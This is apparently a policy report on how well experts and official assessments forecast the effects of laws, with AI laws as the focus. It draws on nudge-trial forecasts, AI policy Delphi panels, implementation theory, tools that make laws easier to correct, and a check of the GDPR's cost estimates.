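The best test of experts on government programmes concerns "nudges", small changes in how an agency communicates, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid bill. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of two American nudge units, teams that run randomised trials for federal agencies and cities. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 similar trials from academic journals. In the published version, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, meaning that researchers and journals tend to leave out trials that find no effect.

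Before releasing the results, they asked 237 people, mostly academics, students and government or non-profit staff, to predict the average effect in the nudge units' trials.

| Forecasters | Median forecast (percentage points) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All 237 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 86 researchers who had run no field experiments | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 42 researchers who had run at least five | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 28 nudge-unit staff | 1.95 | 0.6 |

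The average effect in the nudge units' trials was 1.4 points, so a forecast of zero would have been closer than the median experienced researcher's. Nudge-unit staff did much better, although as far as DellaVigna and Linos know, they had never calculated the average for their own trials. But the staff put the average effect in academic journals at 3.3 points when it was 8.7, so they were not better judges in general. Each group apparently extrapolated from the trials it usually saw. For an AI bill, this is an argument for asking people who see the ordinary cases, such as inspectors and compliance staff, before people who read about the notable ones.

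Each forecaster also read descriptions of three of the 14 nudges and predicted how well each would work. They tended to predict larger effects for the nudges that worked better, but the relationship was so weak that chance could explain it. That is discouraging for legislators, who often have to choose between two drafts and need to know which will have the larger effect.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied a much wider set of 53,298 forecasts on 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in a project's field did not make people more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Because some forecasters did well across many studies, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving accurate forecasters more weight,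 as Cooke does, and shrinking the forecasts towards zero.

Experts can be slow to accept bad news about a programme. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (2023), doctoral students, faculty and policy practitioners predicted how many people in a field trial would comply with the treatment and how large its effect would be. Telling some of them that a pilot had found no effect did not make their forecasts less optimistic. Self-declared experts in the subject were especially resistant to this news. Feedback rounds in a Delphi study depend on experts revising their answers when they learn something, and this trial is a reason to check whether they do.

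### What experts predicted about officials

The effects of a law also depend on what agencies do with it. One relevant study, *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023), followed up 73 nudge trials in 30 American cities to see whether the cities kept using the new letters and emails afterwards. They did so in 27 percent of cases, close to the 32 percent that researchers and practitioners had predicted.

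The forecasters were wrong about the reason, however. Cities that had tested a change to a letter they already sent adopted the change in 14 cases out of 21 (67 percent). Cities that had tested an entirely new letter adopted it in 6 cases out of 52 (12 percent). DellaVigna and colleagues think inertia is the main explanation, because someone already has the job of sending an existing letter. The forecasters expected the difference to go the other way. They also expected the test results to influence cities more than they did. Cities adopted 30 percent of the nudges that had clearly worked and 25 percent of those with negative results.

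A forecaster who gets the total right but the mechanism wrong would give legislators bad drafting advice. If agencies running AI laws behave like these cities, a bill that adds questions to an existing inspection is more likely to work than one that creates a new procedure. Experts who shared the 2022 forecasters' beliefs might have recommended the new procedure.

Language models can now serve as experts too. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their experiments and compared the forecasts with results released after the models' training ended. Unlike the median forecaster of the nudge trials, the models clearly beat the benchmark of predicting zero effect. Their ranges also contained the actual result about as often as they should, which Cooke's calibration score rewards. But economists register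 a precise treatment and outcome, and few bills specify either.

### What panels have said about AI policy

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI rules in 2024. They believe it was the first to study the governance of AI itself. Of the 203 experts they invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, and 29 answered at least one. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 5 for how likely and how desirable they were.

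- 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation.
- 46 percent thought severe safety restrictions on larger models unlikely within a few years, and 9 percent thought them likely. Ojanen and colleagues count this as borne out.
- 34 percent thought the AI Act's risk-based approach would stay suitable as general-purpose AI improved, 24 percent doubted it, and 43 percent chose the middle of the scale.
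- Asked what would keep the regulation up to date, 84 percent rated enforcement resources important. Regulatory sandboxes came last of the six options.

The emphasis on enforcement is plausible and useful, but nobody can score these answers for accuracy, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability and respondents may mean different chances by "likely". The organisers also departed from the usual Delphi procedure by not returning first-round answers for revision and by letting new experts join in the second round. The study therefore collected opinions without testing whether feedback improves them.

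The Forecasting Research Institute, the non-profit behind ForecastBench, asks for probabilities in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In the May and June 2026 wave, published in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030.

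Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order was close to what the panel thought might take years, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so the forecast is still open.

In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Impact assessors lack such figures, and the European Commission did not quantify the benefits of its bill. Assessors could use the forecasts in the baseline for a safety bill, but they would still need someone to estimate how much of the risk a particular bill would remove, which is harder.

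Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute also asked 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 ordinary citizens about AI's economic effects. Economists' views on growth and jobs may help set a baseline, but they do not show how employers would respond to an audit rule.

### A forecast from 2022

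Most expert forecasts about AI laws come from people who write down what they expect, without a panel or a procedure. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung in August 2022, is a careful example. They asked whether the AI Act would spread beyond Europe because companies would sell EU-compliant products everywhere (a "de facto" effect) or because other governments would copy the rules (a "de jure" effect). They based their argument on the size of the EU market, the strictness of the rules, and what it would cost companies to maintain two versions of a product.

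| What they expected in 2022 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Negotiators might need another one to two years to finish the Act | Correct: the EU adopted it in May 2024, 21 months later |
| Negotiators might add rules for general-purpose models | Correct |
| Companies would offer some EU-compliant high-risk products abroad, especially medical devices and some software for managing workers | Open, because legislators postponed the high-risk duties |
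| The United States was unlikely to legislate more strictly than the EU | Correct at federal level |
| Other countries would copy parts of the Act, and China was likelier to do so than the United States | Hard to judge without a definition of copying |

Asking whether the US will copy the EU's approach understates how far American politics has moved from it. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws also sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), which also describes a bipartisan draft for a nationwide framework, published in June 2026. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) describes Congress assembling separate pieces that both parties support. Colorado enacted a law in 2024 that, like the EU's, placed its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, but replaced it before it took effect.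 That could count as a success for a forecast that American lawmakers would copy the EU, or as a failure for a forecast that the EU would influence them.

The argument seems to have been least reliable about the EU itself. Siegmann and Anderljung listed the EU's high regulatory capacity as a reason to expect rules that were practical to follow and enforce, and so likely to spread. Missing technical standards and late appointments of national authorities have since made the Act harder to apply. Asking an expert panel "Will the high-risk duties apply on the original date?" might have shown that this assumption was weak, but nobody ran such a panel, so this is a guess.

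They wrote "likely", "modest chance" and "significant chance" instead of giving probabilities. If "likely" means anything from 55 to 90 percent, the Brier score for a prediction that fails could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.81. Two months earlier, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had predicted a "limited Brussels Effect". Legislators in 2022 could not tell how far the two forecasts disagreed. The experts whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in 2024 were still divided on the question.

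### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can matter more than the procedure. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Enforcement officials had no category, although the nudge results suggest that people in their position might be best at forecasting what agencies will do. Only two people from industry answered the first round of the European Delphi study, and only one answered the second. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the panel more favourable to regulation.

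Reputation is a poor way to choose experts. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, experts' ratings of one another correlated negatively with measured performance in a few studies. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them did about as well as weighting everyone equally. Both findings favour Cooke's approach of recruiting experts broadly and weighting them by their performance on seed questions.

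The people who know most about a bill often have a stake in it. In Tech Policy Press' *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, Adam Billen of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, predicted that the federal campaign against state AI laws would have a chilling effect on small states while California and New York pressed ahead. His forecast may well be sincere, but it is also a useful argument for a campaigner.

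Cooke's test does not solve this problem and can make it worse. An expert with a stake can answer the seed questions honestly, earn a large weight, and then skew the forecast itself, which nobody can check for years. Suppose the former inspector in the example now sells audits and says 50 percent of firms will comply instead of 20. The combined estimate rises from 45 to 55 percent with equal weights, and from 26 to 47 percent with performance weights. Delphi's anonymity can also hide from the rest of the panel that an estimate came from a vendor. Organisers can reduce the risk by publishing each expert's interests and recruiting people whose interests conflict.

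Scored elicitations about statutes are very rare. Researchers have mostly used Cooke's method to study physical hazards and public health, including the long eruption on Montserrat. The closest thing to a large test on AI policy is *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which uses 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses to score language models' predictions about whether a policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. Some of the reference answers are opinions that a language model extracted from the expert analyses, so a model that matches them has predicted what experts will write about a policy, and the experts may be wrong.

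An organiser using Cooke's method on an AI bill today would struggle to find ten good seed questions about AI laws, because few of these laws have applied for long enough to produce answers. Privacy and employment law could supply more questions. But nobody has tested whether people who are good at estimating how many firms answer privacy requests are also good at estimating how many will audit their hiring software.

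## The case for adaptable laws over detailed forecasts

Sceptics doubt that an organiser who cannot find ten seed questions about AI laws will gain much by waiting a few years for more of these laws to apply. They think a law's results depend on bargaining between particular officials, companies and courts, and the next law will involve different ones. Nobody can list all the bargains in advance, and a trivial one can hold up the rest. Quade's *Implementation* (1980), a guide for systems analysts, mentions a plan to change rubbish collection in New York City that ran seriously late because it disrupted car pools. The sceptics conclude that legislators should put less effort into predicting what a law will do and more into making it easy to correct.

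The poor record of official forecasts gives some support to the case for adaptable laws. Wiener and Ribeiro report in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro* that several studies found fewer than half of the impact assessments they checked came within 25 percent of the actual result. Some assessments missed because officials had changed the policy after the assessors finished. But researchers have done only a handful of these checks, on samples that may not be typical.

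### Seventy agreements in Oakland

The sceptics' classic example is a jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration (EDA) had $23 million for public works there, which it expected to create 3,000 jobs, mainly for the long-term unemployed. One project was an aircraft hangar. The Port of Oakland would build it with federal money and lease it to an airline, World Airways, which would hire and train local people. Six years later the EDA had spent about $10 million and the programme had produced fewer than 100 jobs.

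According to *The EDA in Oakland*, there was little open conflict, and local officials seemed to favour the plan. Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, first published in 1973, blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". The training plan, for instance, needed approval from the airline, the EDA, two other federal departments and a state agency, and one of the federal departments vetoed it after nearly two years of negotiation. If each of the five had been 95 percent likely to agree, the plan would have had only a 77 percent chance of approval.

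Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each agreement has the same probability p and is independent of the others, the chance of getting them all is p⁷⁰.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 49% |
| 95% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.06% |

Even a programme whose participants almost always agree is therefore more likely to fail than succeed. Implementation researchers call the accumulated shortfall an "implementation deficit".

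### Asking twice

The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials can ask again after a refusal, settle several agreements in one negotiation, or win over a few important participants first so that others want to join. Each tactic greatly raises the overall chance of success, even if the chance of agreement on the first request stays at 95 percent.

| What officials do | Chance of success |
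|---|---|
| Make 70 separate requests, once each | 2.8% |
| Ask once more after a refusal, with the same 95% chance | 84% |
| Ask once more after a refusal, with a 50% chance | 17% |
| Bundle the 70 agreements into 10 packages, with a 95% chance for each | 60% |
| Win the first 10 agreements at 95%, after which the other 60 rise to 99.5% | 44% |

In the second row, a participant refuses twice 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so the chance of passing all 70 points is 0.9975⁷⁰, or 0.84. This calculation assumes that refusals happen by chance, but some in Oakland did not. World Airways kept objecting to terms that would have let the EDA reclaim money if the airline failed to hire enough people, and the EDA eventually settled for a hiring plan. Bowen counted shrinking the policy as one more way to get agreement, so a programme can pass all 70 points and still deliver much less than legislators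 wanted.

Retrying also takes time. With 70 requests and a 5 percent refusal rate, officials can expect three or four refusals. If each takes three months to resolve and officials handle them one at a time, the programme runs about ten months late.

As Hill and Hupe explain in *Implementing Public Policy*, Bowen also pointed out that the same participants deal with one another repeatedly, including on other business. An agency that blocks a partner today may need its help next month, so cooperation is more likely than multiplying the probabilities implies. Alexander (1989) went further in *Improbable Implementation*, concluding that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special kind of implementation. These criticisms weaken the pessimists' conclusion but don't help forecasters much, because the calculated probability can still be 3 percent or 84 percent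 depending on what they assume.

### Writing the story in advance

Eugene Bardach, a public policy scholar, gave the sceptics specific problems to look for. *The Implementation Game* (1977) describes implementation as a set of games in which participants compete for money, control or an easy life. In "tokenism", someone complies in a way that makes no difference. In "piling on", groups with little interest in a popular programme attach their own aims to it. Others procrastinate, resist outright or divert the money.

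Bardach thought these games too complicated for any formal model and recommended writing scenarios instead. In Quade's account, a designer lists everything the programme needs and who controls it, then imagines what each of those people will do and how the others will respond. If the scenario ends badly, the designer changes the programme and writes a new scenario. For the invented hiring-audit bill, a scenario might have vendors commissioning one-page audits while the agency waits for money to hire inspectors. The designer could then specify what an audit must contain and postpone the audit duty until the agency has staff. Chilson's red-teaming looks for hostile readings of a text, while Bardach's scenarios also cover officials who are merely slow or short of skills.

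He also recommended "fixing the game", meaning that a politician should stay involved after the vote. His model was Frank Lanterman, a California legislator who followed a mental health reform through its implementation day by day, removing obstacles as they appeared. A forecaster can at least ask whether an AI bill has a sponsor who is likely to do the same and stay in office.

Weaver (2012) argues in *But Will It Work?* that the sceptics underrate how often the same problems recur. Agencies neglect tasks that do not fit their existing mission, politicians set deadlines too early, and the people a law covers lack the money, the information or a sufficient reason to comply. Weaver recommends listing the tasks a proposal creates, comparing them with a checklist of such problems, gathering evidence on the worst risks and publishing a report that does not tell legislators how to vote. The nudge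 trials support the idea that some problems are predictable, since cities mostly kept changes to letters they already sent and dropped new letters. Weaver would give the job to public auditors, starting with a trial and a review after four years.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave a different reason for distrusting forecasts. When a technology is new, governments can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsealed roads. The European Commission made a similar misjudgement in 2021, when its proposal for the AI Act left out general-purpose models.

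Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not advise them to wait. In the invented audit bill, a loose definition covered 6,000 firms instead of 2,000, which added $96 million to the cost. If the audits are yearly, correcting the definition one year sooner saves that amount, whether or not anyone foresaw the mistake.

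### Five tools

Drafters have several ways to make a law easier to correct. They differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Tool | What it does | If nobody acts | An AI law that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it | The law lapses | Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024) |
| Review clause | Requires officials to report on the law by a set date | The law stays as it is | California's SB 53 (2025) |
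| Phased application | Starts different duties on different dates | The next duties begin | EU AI Act (2024) |
| Regulatory sandbox | Relaxes rules for a company's supervised trial | The normal rules return when the trial ends | Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) |
| Delegated threshold | Lets an agency change a number in the law | The number stays as it is | EU AI Act |

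Sunset clauses force legislators to decide whether to keep a law. Utah's act, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, was due to lapse in May 2025, a year after it began to apply. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty in the same session. Supporters of adaptable laws hope for roughly this kind of revision, although legislators can have learned little in one year about whether disclosure helps customers.

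Review clauses are easy to ignore, because a report doesn't change the law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether legislators will follow its advice. American agencies have a discouraging record on reviews. Wiener and Ribeiro report that successive presidents ordered agencies to review their old rules, but that very few new rules included a plan for a later review. Agencies have more urgent work, and a review might show that they were wrong.

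The timing of a review matters too. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, argued that studies covering four to six years miss much of what happens to a policy, and proposed covering 10 to 20 years instead. The AI Act requires a full evaluation by August 2029, five years after it entered into force, and the postponement of its high-risk duties will leave evaluators even less to study. Waiting until 2040 would be worse, since the technology will have changed many times by then. Early reviews can probably measure costs and compliance, but they are likely to come too soon to measure most benefits.

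Phased application gives officials and companies time to prepare, and legislators time to reconsider. The AI Act's bans on certain uses applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, with the high-risk duties to follow. Legislators in Brussels and Colorado both used the waiting period to change their laws, but they acted before the duties they changed had applied, so they relied on forecasts and complaints rather than experience. Phasing can also help win votes. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) examines ten environmental laws and treats phased implementation as one way to spread costs and benefits, which affects whether a law passes.

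**Regulatory sandboxes** produce information while the general rules stay in place. Texas allows a trial to last up to 36 months, during which the company reports to the state. Utah's AI office began its sandbox with mental health, and in 2025 legislators passed a law on mental-health chatbots that drew on the office's work. That law is better evidence that the state learned something than a count of participants would be. But Quade distinguishes a small trial from a real experiment, which needs a control group. A sandbox usually has none, and its participants are closely supervised volunteers. Officials can learn which rules get in a company's way, but not how much harm the rules would prevent among companies that stayed out.

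**Delegated thresholds** let regulators update a number in a law when it goes out of date. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change that figure unless the Parliament or the member states object. Agencies seem most likely to use such a power when the statute gives them a formula. California's privacy agency raised the revenue threshold in the state's privacy law from $25 million to $26.625 million in January 2025 because the law requires it to adjust the threshold for inflation. Nobody has a comparable formula for how dangerous a given amount of computing is.

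### Who gets to adapt the law

Opponents of adaptable laws object that they move decisions from elected legislators to officials. Whoever sets a threshold decides who must obey the law, and Chilson's warnings about ambitious enforcers apply more strongly when the enforcer can also change the threshold. California legislators seem to have taken this objection seriously. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold, while SB 53 only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. The drawback is that each update needs another vote.

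Vague wording in a law is riskier than an explicit power to change a number. Weaver warns that officials can lose a great deal of time arguing over what an ambiguous law means, and can bend it towards their own objectives. In the United States, a judge may also end up defining a term that legislators left vague for experts to refine, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

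Companies object that compliance costs more per year when a law expires early. Suppose the invented audit bill requires a record-keeping system that costs $60,000. That works out to $6,000 a year if the law lasts ten years and $30,000 a year if it lapses after two. A firm that expects the law to lapse has a reason to put off the purchase and lobby against renewal. If many firms wait, legislators will have little evidence about the law when they vote on whether to keep it. Renewal also gives other groups a chance to attach their own provisions to a bill that has to pass.

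The sceptics' arithmetic also applies to corrections. Suppose officials have an 80 percent chance of carrying out a review on time, the review has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault, and legislators then have a 50 percent chance of fixing it. The chance of a correction is 20 percent. Four such reviews would raise it to 59 percent if their outcomes were independent, but a legislature that ignored one report may well ignore the next.

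Drafters also cannot avoid forecasting by making a law adaptable, since they have to predict which parts will need to change and who will want to change them. In the audit bill, the definition of hiring software is likely to go out of date, and an agency could update it each year. But vendors would have strong reason to press an agency to relax the rule that auditors must be independent, so legislators would do better to write that rule into the statute.

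## Were the cost forecasts for privacy laws right?

Assessors disagree with supporters of adaptable laws about how useful a cost estimate is when it is made before a law applies. Researchers can test this by comparing old estimates with what companies later spent. They have mostly done this for environmental and workplace safety rules, whose costs American agencies have estimated for decades. Privacy laws have a shorter record, but they resemble AI laws more closely, because complying with either consists largely of documents, staff time and legal advice.

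### The record for environmental and safety rules

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official estimates with later measurements for 28 rules, most of them from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three. The summary of the paper's 1999 draft lists 12 overestimates and six underestimates among 25 rules. However, the draft's table shows only two underestimates, plus six rules that the researchers could not classify.

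EPA and OSHA overestimated the cost per plant or per ton of pollution about as often as they underestimated it. Their forecasts of total cost were too high mainly because companies did less than the agencies expected. The invented bill that requires audits of hiring software, for example, has a forecast cost of $48 million. If each audit costs the predicted $30,000 but half the firms ignore the law, the total falls to $24 million. The forecast is then twice the actual cost, even though it got the price of an audit right, and the public gets half the expected audits. OSHA's 1976 rule on emissions from coke ovens cost more per unit of pollution than OSHA had predicted, but the industry spent far less in total than predicted, largely because companies did not fully comply.

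Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys comparing estimated costs with later ones, and overestimates also outnumbered underestimates in every survey. Simpson wrote that estimates were too high in a majority of cases in each, which is slightly too strong. In the largest survey, by the White House budget office in 2005, agencies had overestimated the costs of 16 rules out of 40, underestimated 12 and got 12 about right. The surveys are not independent, since the budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

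### Why the estimates ran high

Companies often find a cheaper way to comply once they have to. When American officials set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle in the 1970s, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices and destroyed three. EPA's analysts assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulphur dioxide from power station exhaust, but they typically removed about 95 percent.

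Harrington and colleagues also blame the way agencies work. Officials often soften a rule just before they publish it but don't update the cost estimate. Some deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost, because a court may ask them to show that an industry can afford the rule. Companies complain about estimates that are too low, so officials correct them, but nobody has much reason to complain about estimates that are too high.

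The choice of cases may have exaggerated the pattern of overestimates. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 draft used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, although very few regulations do. The draft may have included so many because economists like these rules and permit prices make their costs easy to observe. Agencies had overestimated the cost per unit for at least seven of the eight. Dropping all eight leaves 17 conventional rules, with eight overestimates of total cost and two underestimates, so overestimates are still more common. However, in four of those eight overestimates, companies complied in a substantially different way, or to a different extent, than the agency had expected.

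Nobody can check the cost estimates for rules that agencies abandoned. But if agencies abandon rules that look expensive, those rules probably include more overestimates than the ones they issued, so the missing cases do not explain the pattern of overestimates.

### How an unbiased forecast can usually be too high

Simpson's objection is statistical. Suppose a law will cover either 1,000 or 3,000 firms and will cost each of them either $10,000 or $30,000, with all four combinations equally likely. The total will be $10 million, $30 million, $30 million or $90 million, which averages $40 million. A forecaster who correctly forecasts that average will be too high in three cases out of four, and the ratio of forecast to actual cost will average 1.8. Multiplying uncertain numbers produces a few very expensive outcomes, which raise the average above the typical case.

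Counting overestimates therefore cannot prove that agencies are biased. Simpson instead fitted a line to predict a rule's later cost from its earlier estimate. If estimates are right on average, the line has a slope of 1. For the 18 rules with usable figures, the slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, so the difference from 1 could easily be due to chance. But a slope from about 0.77 to 1.13 would also fit the data, and at 0.77 the typical estimate would be 30 percent too high. In the published version of the paper, Simpson warns against treating the result as strong evidence that estimates are unbiased.

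The same 18 rules are the best evidence that early estimates are informative. The estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in later costs, presumably because they separated large rules from small ones. They were much less reliable for any single rule, ranging from a fifth to 11 times the later cost. A legislator could use such estimates to tell a $10 million bill from a $10 billion one, but not to choose between two drafts whose estimates differ by a third.

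### The €2.3 billion saving

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, legislators adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) forecast that the law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, "purely in terms of administrative burden". Companies operating in several countries had to adapt to up to 27 national privacy laws, and a single law would spare them that cost.

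According to an annex to the full assessment, the European Commission started with 21 million enterprises and assumed that 42 percent of them, or 8.8 million, actually bore the cost of the existing rules. It assumed that 21 percent of these traded across borders and that half of the traders had some kind of establishment abroad. Each would spend €5,000 every five years for every extra country: €2,500 on lawyers, €2,000 on translation and €500 on clerical work. These inputs reproduce the main saving exactly if firms active in "two or three" other countries count as active in two, and firms active in "at least four" count as active in four.

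| Change | Calculation | Effect in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One law replaces many | 2.91 million pairs of a firm and an extra country × €1,000 a year | €2,911 million saved |
| Firms stop notifying regulators of routine data processing | 650,000 notices × €200 | €130 million saved |
| Firms document their compliance | 8.8 million firms × €200, every three years | €582 million spent |
| Firms give people clearer information | 8.8 million firms × €100, once | €882 million spent |
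| More firms report data breaches | 1,000 extra reports × €20,000 | €20 million spent |
| Net | | €1,557 million saved |

The annex's net saving is €1.56 billion, well short of €2.3 billion. Most of the gap probably comes from the €882 million that firms would pay once for clearer information. Without that one-time cost, the yearly saving would be €2.4 billion, and leaving out the saving on notices as well would bring it to €2.3 billion.

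Almost all of the forecast depends on the first row, which assumes that the cost of differing national rules would disappear. If half of that cost remained, the headline saving would fall to less than €0.9 billion. *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), a study that Amazon paid for, reports that national regulators still interpret the GDPR differently, which remains costly for multinational firms. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the old cost remains.

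### What the forecast left out

The Commission derived its 42 percent from a survey of 383 small firms, which asked whether they had a privacy policy on their website and whether they told people how they used their data. The figure therefore excluded, roughly, the firms that were not complying with the old law. That makes sense for measuring what the old law cost, but the new law's much larger fines were bound to make some of the other 12.2 million firms start complying. If a fifth of them had each spent €1,000 a year, the cost would have been €2.4 billion, more than the whole forecast saving.

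The calculation covered only duties to provide information. The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's privacy, before a company uses personal data in a risky way. The Commission priced a small assessment at €14,000 and a large one at €149,000, but did not estimate how many companies would carry one out. About 164,000 small assessments a year would cancel the €2.3 billion saving, or fewer than one for every 50 of the 8.8 million firms.

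It did give a total for data protection officers, the employees who check that an organisation follows the law. It expected 40,000 large companies to need one, at €80,000 a year each, and assumed that 90 percent already had someone doing the job. The estimated cost was therefore €320 million, but would have been €3.2 billion without that assumption. For small firms, it assumed that one in a thousand would handle risky data and buy four hours of outside advice a year, for €9.8 million in total.

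### The gloomier forecasts

The British government disagreed within the year that the draft would save money. According to *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals*, a November 2012 report by the law firm Hunton, the Ministry of Justice concluded that the proposal's burdens would "far outweigh" its benefits. It expected a net cost to the United Kingdom of £100 million to £360 million a year.

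The think tank ECIPE produced a far larger estimate for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The worst case in ECIPE's *The Economic Importance of Getting Data Protection Right* (2013) was a loss of 0.8 to 1.3 percent of the EU's GDP, or more than €100 billion a year. That scenario assumed that companies could no longer rely on the usual legal arrangements for sending data abroad, so the law would seriously disrupt those flows. The EU's top court did strike down two agreements on data transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, but it let companies keep using standard contracts. Because ECIPE's condition was never fully met, its forecast, like Chilson's forecasts about SB 1047, cannot be scored.

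Another consultancy, London Economics, surveyed British businesses for the UK's privacy regulator in 2013, and 87 percent could not estimate what the proposal would cost them. That is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts, because assessors usually get their cost figures by asking companies.

### Two counts that can be checked

Some of the Commission's inputs can be checked against counts that regulators or professional bodies later published. The Commission expected about 4,000 data breach reports a year, of which telecoms companies were already making 3,000. By 2024, regulators in Europe were receiving more than 300 a day, or over 100,000 a year, according to the law firm DLA Piper. At the €20,000 per report that the Commission assumed, those reports would cost more than €2 billion a year. The true cost is probably much lower, since many reports concern small mistakes such as an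 email sent to the wrong person, but the number of reports was at least 25 times what the Commission expected.

The number of data protection officers also far exceeded the forecast. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, a trade body, estimated in 2019 that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered one. The Commission's tables covered at most 50,000 companies. They were based on a draft that required an officer in every company with more than 250 employees. As with the AI Act, legislators then changed the draft, replacing that threshold with a test based on what an organisation does with data. The 500,000 also includes public bodies, which the Commission had not counted, and many organisations gave the job to an existing employee, so the comparison is weak evidence about cost.

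### What economists measured after 2018

Most studies of the GDPR's effects compare covered and uncovered people or firms before and after the law took effect in May 2018. If European firms cut their data storage by 20 percent while American firms increased theirs by 5 percent, the researchers would attribute the difference to the law. The method fails if the law also changes what the American firms do, which is likely when large companies apply European rules worldwide.

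- **Web traffic.** Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver studied 1,084 online firms through Adobe's analytics software. Recorded page views and online sales from European users fell by about 12 percent. Part of the fall came from users who refused tracking and so vanished from the records, though they may still have visited.
- **Tracking.** Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used data from a company that tracks customers on travel websites. It observed 12.5 percent fewer consumers after the GDPR, but it could follow the remaining ones about 8 percent better.
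- **Data storage.** Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European and American customers of a cloud computing provider. The European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 percent less computing, as if data had become 20 percent more expensive.
- **Apps.** Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.
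- **Market concentration.** Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg checked which outside technology suppliers 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR applied, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018.

Not all of these effects are costs. A firm that stores 26 percent less personal data may have lost something valuable, or it may have deleted records it had no good reason to keep, as legislators wanted. Researchers also disagree about how much of the effect on apps the law caused. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a paper for the French privacy regulator's conference that May, cites the app study as a case where the regulation's effects are hard to separate from those of a private company's own actions, here Google's.

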